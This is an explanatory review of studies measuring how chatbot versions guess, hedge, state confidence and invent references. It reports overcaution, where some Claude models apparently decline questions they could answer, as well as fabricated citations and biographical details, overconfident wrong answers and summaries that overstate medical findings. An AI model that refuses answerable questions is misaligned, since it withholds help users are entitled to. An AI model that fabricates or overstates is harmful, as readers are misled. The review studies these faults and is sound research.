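The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, defined using six reference models of increasing ability. A question belongs to tier 5, for example, if the fifth model answers it correctly and the fourth does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, tier 5 one about when the town of Eliot in Maine was founded, and tier 7 one about which body of water a small river in northern Russia flows into.

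Li tested 201 models from 27 companies, often counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. Gemini 3 Flash graded each reply as right, wrong or declined. Questions about computer scientists had an extra grade for replies that named the right field but gave no evidence of knowing the person.

Li reports that when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did not answer correctly on tiers 5 to 7, where most models run out of knowledge, they gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98% to 99% of the time. For GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, the two small models of the next generation, the rate was 3% to 4%.

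Li gives an average of 11% for Claude models and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The text defines these figures as guess rates, but they match the paper's detailed results only as shares of all replies, including correct ones. Guess rates recalculated from those results average about 18% over 25 Claude entries and are about 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is large for Gemini because it answered nearly all the questions in tiers 5 and 6 correctly.

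The next table shows the same calculation for several product lines, oldest version first. The rates are approximate because the published results are rounded and half-right answers about researchers complicate the count. Unless marked otherwise, the rates are for the standard setting, without optional extra reasoning.

| Product line | Guess rate on the three hardest tiers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, full-size GPT models | GPT-3.5 Turbo 61%, GPT-4 28%, GPT-4 Turbo 62%, GPT-4o 17%, GPT-4.1 98%, GPT-5 39%, GPT-5.1 17%, GPT-5.2 25%, GPT-5.3 43%, GPT-5.4 59%, GPT-5.5 91% |
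| OpenAI, mini models | GPT-4o mini 68%, GPT-4.1 mini 99%, GPT-5 mini 4%, GPT-5.4 mini 44% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | Opus 4 4%, Opus 4.1 7%, Opus 4.5 29%, Opus 4.6 36%, Opus 4.7 14%, Opus 4.8 9% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 3.7 28%, Sonnet 4 4%, Sonnet 4.5 9%, Sonnet 4.6 45%, Sonnet 5 26% |
| Google, Gemini Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 28% |
| Google, Gemini Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash 90%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 22%, Gemini 3 Flash 96% |
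| Google, open-weight Gemma | Gemma 2 27B 23%, Gemma 3 27B 99%, Gemma 4 31B 77% |
| xAI | Grok 3 57%, Grok 4 30%, Grok 4.20 100%, Grok 4.20 with reasoning 21% |
| DeepSeek | V3 49%, V3.1 17%, V3.2 31%, V4 Pro 10%, V4 Pro with reasoning 63% |
| Meta, 70-billion-parameter Llama | Llama 3 12%, Llama 3.1 7%, Llama 3.3 16% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 35%, Kimi K2.5 with reasoning 63%, Kimi K2.6 with reasoning 26% |

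The test has had serious problems. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, examined an earlier version of the paper and judged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%), mostly hard ones, to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers in the key. About a quarter of the questions on researchers used a name that at least two established researchers shared. According to newer surveys, the answer key also named the wrong mountain as the highest in Bangladesh. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review.

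Their other main objection was that the penalty for wrong answers could change a model's estimated size severalfold. That matters little here, because guess rates don't involve a penalty. The faulty questions matter more, since a model that answers correctly is marked as having guessed if the answer key is wrong. Li has since removed 89 questions, and the rates above come from the remaining 1,311. Some errors probably remain, but every model faced the same ones, and they could hardly produce a swing from 17% to 91% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

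Reasoning has no consistent effect on guessing. Turning it on raised the guess rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 22% to 78% and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 10% to 63%, but lowered Grok 4.20's to 21%. Without reasoning, Grok 4.20 gave a wrong answer to practically every question it failed to get right. A comparison between two versions can therefore give opposite results depending on whether reasoning is on.

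A low guess rate can also hide over-abstention, as Anthropic's Sonnet models show. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of questions correctly and 8% wrongly, and declined the other 15%. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered 15% correctly and only 1% wrongly, and declined 85%. By guess rate alone, the newer model looks much better at admitting ignorance. Li suspects that it could still have answered most of the questions correctly but had become too quick to decline, though the results cannot prove it.

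The evidence is better for Claude Opus 4.1, because Li tested it both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its right answers on tier 5 rose from 25% to 71%, while its wrong answers rose from 1% to only 6%. The model had no search tool, so reasoning could not have supplied new facts. Unless many of the extra right answers were lucky guesses, the model already had that knowledge and, without reasoning, either declined to use it or failed to retrieve it. Its guess rate rose from 7% to 17% with reasoning, but most people would still find those answers more useful.

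### Why the tests seem to disagree about GPT-5

AA-Omniscience puts GPT-5's guess rate at 81%, while Li mentions rates of 3% to 4% for GPT-5 models. Model size explains much of this difference. Li's low figures are for GPT-5 mini and nano, while the full-size GPT-5 guessed about 39% of the time in Li's test. SimpleQA, described earlier, shows the same split between the small models and the large one.

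Reasoning effort does not appear to explain the remaining gap between 39% and 81%. The AA-Omniscience figure is for high effort, but Li tested GPT-5 both at its standard setting and with extra reasoning, and found guess rates of 39% and 40%. Even the more expensive GPT-5 Pro reached only 48%.

At first sight, differences in the instructions don't explain why GPT-5 guessed more in AA-Omniscience than in Li's study. Every question in AA-Omniscience comes with a warning that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, while Li's general instruction is only to answer directly and concisely. Based on the instructions alone, GPT-5 should have guessed less in AA-Omniscience.

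But 43% of the questions in Li's three hardest tiers ask about a computer scientist and include the instruction "If you don't know who this person is, say so." They also ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A model with no information about the person would have to invent two details that fit together, which may make it more likely to decline.

The subject matter probably plays a part too. An unfamiliar name is a fairly clear sign that a model lacks the answer. Questions in AA-Omniscience are more often about a precise detail of something the model does know, such as the type of error that a certain JavaScript command produces, so the model has plenty of related material from which to build a plausible answer. The type of question also made a large difference in Li's results. Across all models, 37% to 47% of replies to questions about founding years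 were wrong, compared with fewer than 1% for capitals, because almost any four-digit number looks like a possible year.

The partly correct answers lower AA-Omniscience's guess rates a little, but the test's strictness about detail raises them. Under its rules, "1.5" is a wrong answer if the key lists the software version as "1.5.0". The models were not told in either test how many points they would lose for a wrong answer.

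GPT-5 is not the only model whose guess rate differs between the two tests. Li also tested twelve of the models for which the first table gives a published AA-Omniscience rate rather than an estimate. Eight of them guessed clearly less often in Li's test. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, guessed 48% of the time in AA-Omniscience and 9% in Li's test, and Grok 4 guessed 64% and 30% of the time. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.20 with reasoning had nearly equal rates in both tests, while GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro guessed more often in Li's. Guess rates therefore depend as much on the questions as on the models, so the direction of change within each test is better evidence than the rates themselves.

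### How each company's models changed

In both tests, **OpenAI's** GPT-5.1 guessed less than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 guessed far more than GPT-5.1. Li's test also covers the versions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and the guessing rate rises with each version, from 17% to 91%. In AA-Omniscience, the rate fell again with GPT-6 Astra.

A rising guess rate did not always mean more wrong answers. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so its 86% guess rate applied to fewer remaining questions than GPT-5's 81% did. About 37% of GPT-5.5's replies were wrong, compared with 49% of GPT-5's. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* points out that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its rivals but also more wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 answered only about 20% of the questions wrongly.

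Guess rates for **Anthropic's** models also rose and fell, but were usually lower. In Li's test, the rate rose from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, then fell in Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Sonnet models followed a similar pattern, peaking at Sonnet 4.6. The two tests' results don't always match. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7, the guess rate fell from 48% to 36% in AA-Omniscience but doubled from 7% to 14% in Li's test.

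In November 2025, three Claude models had the lowest guess rates in AA-Omniscience. By autumn 2026, Claude had lost that lead. Opus 5.5 had a guess rate of 50% and Fable 5.1 about 70%, far higher than those of either Gemini 4 model. Fable 5.1 was also the most accurate model listed, answering 68% of questions correctly, so it answered only about 22% incorrectly despite its high guess rate.

**xAI's** models guessed less from version to version when reasoning was on. In AA-Omniscience, the rate was 64% for Grok 4, then 22% and 17% for the first two releases of Grok 4.20. In Li's results, it fell from 57% for Grok 3 to 30% for Grok 4 and 21% for Grok 4.20 with reasoning. With reasoning off, the rate rose with Grok 4.20.

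**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download, show no common trend. Kimi's guess rate rose from K2 to K2.5, then fell sharply with K2.6, a drop that appears in both tests. DeepSeek's went down, up and down again in the standard setting. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models stayed between 7% and 16%, while Google's Gemma models of roughly 30 billion parameters went from 23% to 99% and then 77%. The blog post *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* concludes that a tendency to guess is a trait of a particular version, not of a model family, and these results support that conclusion.

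Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently guess less. Shortly before the October 2026 revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guess rate on their leaderboard, at 1%. A model of that size can store few expert-level facts, so it probably declined to answer almost every question.

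Guess rates have fallen most clearly in **Google's** leading models. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's guess rate in AA-Omniscience was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which puts it at roughly 80% or higher, and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 85%. The rate then fell to 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy rose only from 53% to about 55%, so greater knowledge could not explain a drop of that size. The rate in Li's test also fell sharply, from 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the second figure is based almost entirely on tier 7.

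The trend did not extend to Google's faster and cheaper Flash models, at least up to Gemini 3. In Li's test, the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed much less than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the guessing rate rose back to 96% with Gemini 3 Flash.

With Gemini 4, Google's leading models declined far more often than their closest rivals. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, and it declined or partially answered the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and about 17% wrong.

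## Hedging words and stated confidence

Most guess rates score a wrong answer the same way whether the chatbot says "probably 1932" or "1932". If a new version guesses as often as the old one but hedges more, a test that measures only how often it declines to answer won't show the change. Counting hedges would show it, but not whether the hedges are useful to readers.

Suppose two models each make 100 claims, get 80 of them right and hedge 20.

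| | Hedged and wrong | Hedged and right | Unhedged and wrong | Unhedged and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Model B | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

Models A and B hedge equally often, but only A's hedges help a reader find errors. Someone who double-checks only the hedged claims will catch 16 of A's 20 errors but only 4 of B's, about as many as they would catch by checking 20 claims at random. An unhedged claim is wrong 5% of the time if it comes from A and 20% if it comes from B.

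### Hedge counts in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) counted hedged answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on tests that psychologists designed to measure how well people understand social situations. They ran the tests in English and German in November 2023. In the Story Comprehension Test, the model reads seven short stories and explains after each one why a character said or did something. In one story, a guest who expects a friend's marriage to fail tells her at the wedding that she will be very happy. In the Faux Pas Test, the model must notice an awkward remark and explain what went wrong.

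Two raters marked an answer as hedged if it contained one or more expressions of uncertainty, such as "maybe", regardless of the number. The table gives the average number of hedged answers per run, over ten runs.

| Test | Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Comprehension (7 answers) | English | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Story Comprehension (7 answers) | German | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Faux Pas (54 scored answers) | English | 16.1 | 19.4 |
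| Faux Pas (54 scored answers) | German | 18.7 | 22.5 |

The number of hedged answers rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in three of the four comparisons. It fell in the German story test, possibly because GPT-4 understood the stories better, scoring 12.3 points out of 14 to GPT-3.5's 7.9. In the English story test, the score rose only from 7.8 to 8.9, yet the number of hedged answers doubled. These counts are small, though, and a single story can affect them. Of the 21 answers GPT-4 hedged across all ten English runs, 10 were about the same ironic remark.

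On some stories, the models' hedging did not match their accuracy. In German, GPT-4 earned full marks on the story about irony in every run, but hedged its answers in seven runs out of ten, more than on any other story. In English, GPT-3.5 earned 15% of the available points on a more elaborate irony story and never hedged its answers.

Both models hedged far more than people do. The paper's co-author Nora Vetter and other researchers had earlier given the story test to adults and adolescents, who hedged about 6% of their answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues point out that the models' hedges may reflect real uncertainty or only a habit of style learned in training.

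### Whether a hedge signals lower confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, for instance only when its confidence is high. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked each model every question several more times and counted how many new answers contradicted each sentence of the first one. If one new answer in ten contradicted a sentence, they scored the model's internal confidence in that sentence as 0.9. They then averaged these scores over all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think".

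If a model used different hedges to mark different levels of confidence, its average confidence would vary widely from phrase to phrase. Liu and Cohan measured this variation as the standard deviation of the averages divided by their mean. It was 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.08 for its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, so the newer model's choice of phrase was a weaker guide to its confidence.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. But much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which the researchers had treated as another kind of phrase. When they left those sentences out, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader could learn something from whether that model hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

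The narrower spread in Gemini 3 Flash could also arise because the newer model repeats itself more, which would move the averages for all its phrases towards 1 and bunch them together even if it chose its words in the same way. Across the 13 models, Liu and Cohan found no clear link between the spread and the range of internal confidence, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for one pair of models. They also told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, so the results don't show how often either version hedges unprompted. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, so consistency doesn't show that its answers are correct.

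In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested hedging without such an instruction. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the centre gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the article in the first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in 15 replies and never declined to answer. Even if all 15 signals accompanied wrong answers, 119 of its 134 errors, or 89%, came without warning.

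The Tow Center ran each query once and did not repeat the test with later versions, so ChatGPT's result can't show a trend. The test did include two versions of xAI's Grok. Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than Grok 2 but also gave more wrong answers, which the Tow Center's researchers attribute mainly to its tendency to give definite answers instead of declining.

### Stronger claims in summaries and rewrites

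When chatbots summarise other people's writing, they can also keep or drop its hedges. For example, a summary of a paper may leave out a scientist's caveat that a finding applies only to the patients in one trial.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the quantity or group it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a vein operation "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical option. DeepSeek's summary called it a safe and effective treatment option for such patients.

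The researchers chose four older models when they began the study in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025. The table covers each model's summaries of 100 medical abstracts, written in response to a plain request. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, and the table shows, for each model, how many more summaries than abstracts contained one.

| Company | Older models | Newer models |
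|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo +14, GPT-4 Turbo +30 | GPT-4o +45, GPT-4.5 +21 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B +31 | Llama 3.3 70B +69 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 −1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet +11, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +20 |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek +26 |

Meta's pair is the cleanest comparison, because the researchers ran both models through an API with the same settings. They tested the older OpenAI and Anthropic models through the API but the newer ones in the chatbot apps, which may explain part of the differences between versions. GPT-4.5 also broke the pattern by broadening fewer conclusions than GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's figures rise from version to version, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any Claude model and the original abstracts.

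Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* (2025) used these results to claim that models become less "intelligent" with each new version, which is broader than the study supports. Some of the changes the study counts are mild, such as changing "was associated" to "is associated", and the broadened claims often still contained hedges like "suggests" or "may". A summary can keep every "may" and still extend a result from one group of patients to everyone, so the study measures how broad the claims are, not how many hedges remain.

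In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it. They asked models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers or rewrite them as news, and to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports or simplify them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. To check these judgments, the team had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs. People often disagreed with one another, but GPT-5.4 mini's judgments correlated more strongly with their consensus than the average person's did (0.47 compared with 0.34).

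Averaged over the four tasks, the five main models changed the certainty of 30% to 49% of sentences. Most of them made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain. In one case, a radiologist listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of a chest scan, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for medical text. Claude 4.5 Haiku increased the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times.

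To see whether larger models do better, the researchers gave the news task to several sizes from three companies.

| Company | Model, smallest first | Certainty changed | Made more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 74.8% | 49.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% |
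| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% |

The larger Claude models preserved certainty better, but they also belong to later releases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of generation. When the same three models paraphrased radiology sentences, they changed the certainty of 29%, 27% and 27% of them, which is almost no improvement. The OpenAI models share a version number and show no overall gain from size.

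The two studies' findings differ on what helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and that setting the models to choose words with the least randomness cut those odds by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the models changed certainty more often at the least random setting. Their instructions to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty lowered the share of altered news sentences from 64.3% to 41.9%, on average across the models. The main effect of the instruction about certainty was that the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them.

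### What a record of everyday hedging would require

Measuring whether chatbots hedge more or less than they did in 2022 would require a fixed set of prompts, preferably drawn from real conversations and free of any request to hedge. Researchers would have to run the prompts several times on each version while it was still available, both in the app and through the API. The results from German and English suggest that testing in one language isn't enough.

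Newer chatbot versions may write longer answers, which would contain more hedges even if the model qualified the same share of its claims, so researchers would have to count hedges per claim. They would also have to separate hedges from general disclaimers and check any automatic labels by hand. They would need to know which claims were true as well, because an increase in hedging alone would not show whether readers were better informed.

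None of these studies of hedging meets these conditions. Holl-Etten and colleagues compared only two versions, on stories about social situations, and Liu and Cohan asked for hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee covered the most versions over the longest period, but they measured how broad the claims were. The studies don't establish whether chatbots hedge more in ordinary conversation than they did in 2022.

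### Asking chatbots how well they did

Percentages are easier to compare than words. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to complete five tasks and then estimate how many answers they got right. The tasks were predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, identifying quick sketches, answering trivia, and answering questions about an unnamed university that nobody could look up. The researchers typed the questions into the chatbot apps by hand, using whichever version was current.

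They collected the data between November 2023 and March 2025. They describe this period as a year and a half, while Bittel calls it two years in the university's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. The table gives the average estimated score minus the average actual score, in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence.

| | Football, 2023–24 | Oscars, March 2024 | Sketches, May–June 2024 | Trivia, January–February 2025 | University questions, March 2025 |
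|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 +1 | GPT-3.5 +7 | GPT-4 +18 | GPT-4o +15 | GPT-4o +22 |
| Google | Bard +9 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra 0 | Gemini 1.5 Flash +67 | Gemini 1.5 Flash +30 | Gemini 2.0 Flash +12 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | – | – | 3.5 Sonnet −5 | 3.7 Sonnet +3 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | – | 3.5 Haiku +2 | 3.5 Haiku +11 |
| People | −2 | +7 | +2 | −8 | +4 |

In the table's first row, overconfidence rises with each version, but the task also changed each time. Two models were tested in both of the last two studies without a change of version, and their overconfidence still rose, by nine points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and seven for GPT-4o. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet is no larger than that, so it may have nothing to do with the new release.

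Cash and colleagues conclude that newer versions apparently hadn't become better at judging themselves. That is fair if it means only that overconfidence persisted. The data can't show whether any company's models improved or got worse, because the study gave no two versions the same task.

Doing a task also did little to improve the chatbots' estimates of their own scores. Before the main round of sketches, GPT-4 predicted that it would identify 13.2 of 20. It identified 12.5 and afterwards estimated that it had identified 16.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified fewer than one sketch on average but raised its estimate from 10.0 to 14.4. People identified 12.4 and lowered their estimate slightly, from 13.1 to 12.9.

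A model can estimate its total score accurately and still fail to identify which answers are wrong. On the university questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate was only three points too high. The researchers also asked for its confidence in each answer and measured how well those figures separated right answers from wrong ones. The result was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

One reason for such low scores may be that many models have reported high confidence almost regardless of the question. On US medical exam questions, GPT-3.5's typical confidence rating was 100 out of 100, according to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or higher for 99% of its right answers and 94% of its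 wrong ones, so a high score was of very little use in judging whether an answer was right.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam avoids the problem of changing tasks. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it as a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. Scale AI's leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reports accuracy and calibration error for successive models. Each model gives an answer and a percentage for its confidence, a method Scale AI took from Wei and colleagues.

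To compute the error, a program sorts the answers by stated confidence and divides them into groups. In each group, it subtracts the share of right answers from the average confidence and squares the difference. It then averages the squares, giving larger groups more weight, and takes the square root:

calibration error = √( Σ (group size / all answers) × (confidence − accuracy)² )

If a chatbot states 90% confidence in each of 50 answers and 30% in each of another 50, but only 10% of each group are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 80 and 20 percentage points. The root-mean-square calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²), or about 58 points. This is more than the simple average of 50 because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Squaring also prevents overconfidence in one group from cancelling out underconfidence in another.

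The first models Scale AI tested got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had errors above 80. By August 2025, errors ranged from 34 to 89. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly (Texas A&M University, 2026), and GPT-5 answered 25.3% (University of Sydney, 2026). The leaderboard entries with those accuracies have errors of 89 and 50, respectively.

GPT-5's greater knowledge explains part of that fall. If GPT-5 had stated the same confidence as GPT-4o, its additional right answers would have lowered the error by roughly 23 points. The error fell by 39 points, so GPT-5 must also have reported lower confidence. Lee's test with anonymous exam answers, described earlier, found a change in the same direction between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol.

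The exam's design exaggerates the improvement. Its organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. This selected for those models' mistakes, including confident ones, but not for GPT-5's, because GPT-5 didn't yet exist. Progress was also uneven. Two models on the August 2025 leaderboard had nearly the same accuracy, 21.6% and 20.3%, but their calibration errors were 72 and 34.

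Accuracy has since risen a great deal. The University of Sydney puts Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 38.3%, and Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2% on a newer "Diamond" version of the exam. Higher accuracy reduces the calibration error even if a model never expresses doubt. A model that is right half the time and always reports 100% confidence would have an error of 50, the same as GPT-5's.

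## Invented references and details

When a chatbot doesn't know something, it can say so or make something up. Asking it for academic references tests this more directly than measuring hedging or confidence does, because researchers can check whether each work it names exists.

Fabrication means inventing something rather than getting a real thing wrong. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher who is not widely known, asked dozens of models for his biography and checked the replies. GPT-4 made an ordinary mistake by dating his doctorate to 2009 instead of 2008. Grok 4 credited him with awards he had never won, which is fabrication.

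References are useful for comparing model versions over time because anyone can look them up in a catalogue and researchers have repeatedly tested chatbots' references since 2023. A paper that appears in no catalogue is probably invented, though catalogues miss some real works. Studies use different prompts and different rules for what counts as a match, so it is again safest to compare versions within one study.

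### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had each of the two models write 42 short papers in April 2023. The papers were of the kind American first-year students write, on topics such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. Walters and Wilder searched for every reference in databases, search engines and publishers' sites. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors roughly matched those of a real work, and treated a wrong journal or year as an error.

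| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References supplied | 222 | 414 |
| Invented works | 55% | 18% |
| Real works with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |
| Papers with fewer than five references | 12 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The prompt required at least five scholarly sources but gave no instructions for cases where the model could not supply that many real ones. GPT-3.5 supplied fewer than five in 12 papers, but this doesn't suggest that it was avoiding invention, since it invented more than half of the references it did supply. GPT-4 always supplied at least five. It averaged 9.9 references per paper, about 1.8 of them invented, while GPT-3.5 averaged 5.3, with 2.9 invented. Without its invented references, GPT-4 would still have averaged more than five per paper. Of the 84 papers, only one, by GPT-3.5, included a warning that its references were not actual sources.

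### A larger audit in 2026

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models, including an older and a newer small model from each of OpenAI and Anthropic. Naser asked the models for influential papers or recent advances on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, making each request three times. Software looked up the references in three databases and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year. The main results count any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated.

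| Model | References supplied | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The cut-off of 80 greatly overstates fabrication. Naser had a model with web search check 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. With the lower cut-off, OpenAI's models still improve, but by 7 points instead of 34, and Anthropic's still decline, but by 4 points instead of 8.

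The instructions "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and "List at least 8 papers" conflicted whenever a model was confident of fewer than eight. GPT-5 mini supplied fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o mini, which suggests that it gave more weight to the first instruction. Claude 4.5 Haiku supplied 12% fewer references than its predecessor, but a larger number of them scored below 65 (about 1,560 compared with 1,490).

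An easier task may also partly explain GPT-5 mini's low rate. Naser had the models pick five papers from a supplied list as well, and the totals seem to include those replies. Across all ten models, 55.0% of references failed the main test when the models were asked for influential papers and 74.1% when they were asked for recent ones, but the overall rate was about 42%, which is too low to be an average of the two. If the supplied papers account for the difference, a model that listed few papers from memory would look accurate mainly because it had copied most of its references.

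Naser concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, since none appeared in a control test without such a request. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so the test can't show whether they invent references when a prompt doesn't mention citations.

### References nobody asked for

Models sometimes cite invented work without being asked for references. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 90 research-level mathematics problems each, without internet access. One AI system extracted the references from each model's written reasoning, and another searched the web for them.

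| Older and newer model | References per attempt | Fake references per attempt | Share that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4 Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 0.5, 11.6 | 10.2%, 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 0.1, 8.3 | 5.3%, 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 1.4, 7.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | 22.2%, 14.7% |

All four newer models produced more fake references per attempt, although the share of references that were fake rose in only two pairs. The models could have returned no references without failing the task. Son and colleagues suggest that companies now train models with search tools and reward them for citing sources, so the models invent sources to cite when they have no search tool. They present this as a hypothesis because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training data.

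Changing a model's instructions can reduce invented references as much as moving to a new version. When the researchers told an older Qwen3 model to attempt each problem and state which steps remained unresolved, the share of its responses with fabricated references fell from 38% to 7%.

### One missing reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked for only one reference at a time. They removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it from memory, with full details. A reference counted as real if the paper existed, even if it didn't support the passage. The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, shows a guess rate that counts invented papers as wrong answers.

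| Model | Named a real paper | Invented a paper | Declined | Invented when it named no real paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.1% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 36.4% | 0.5% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.9% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.1% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 98% |
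| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.7% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 16% |

OpenAI's models became much less likely to invent a reference, but only because they named real papers more often. GPT-5.5 gave a reference, real or invented, almost as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo had three years earlier.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to decline more than half the requests, and it seems to have declined many that it could have answered with a real paper. It invented papers 8 percentage points less often than Opus 4.6, but it also named real ones 43 points less often. Of the references it supplied, 21% were invented, compared with 19% for Opus 4.6. That share should have fallen if Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it had no real paper to offer. The comparison is rough because some models saw only part of the set of passages.

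A reference to a real paper can still contain invented details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet listed the authors correctly in only 29% of references with a working identifier. Models that got the authors wrong typically gave the right first author and made up the others. The scoring accepted "et al.", so they could have given the first author and left out the rest.

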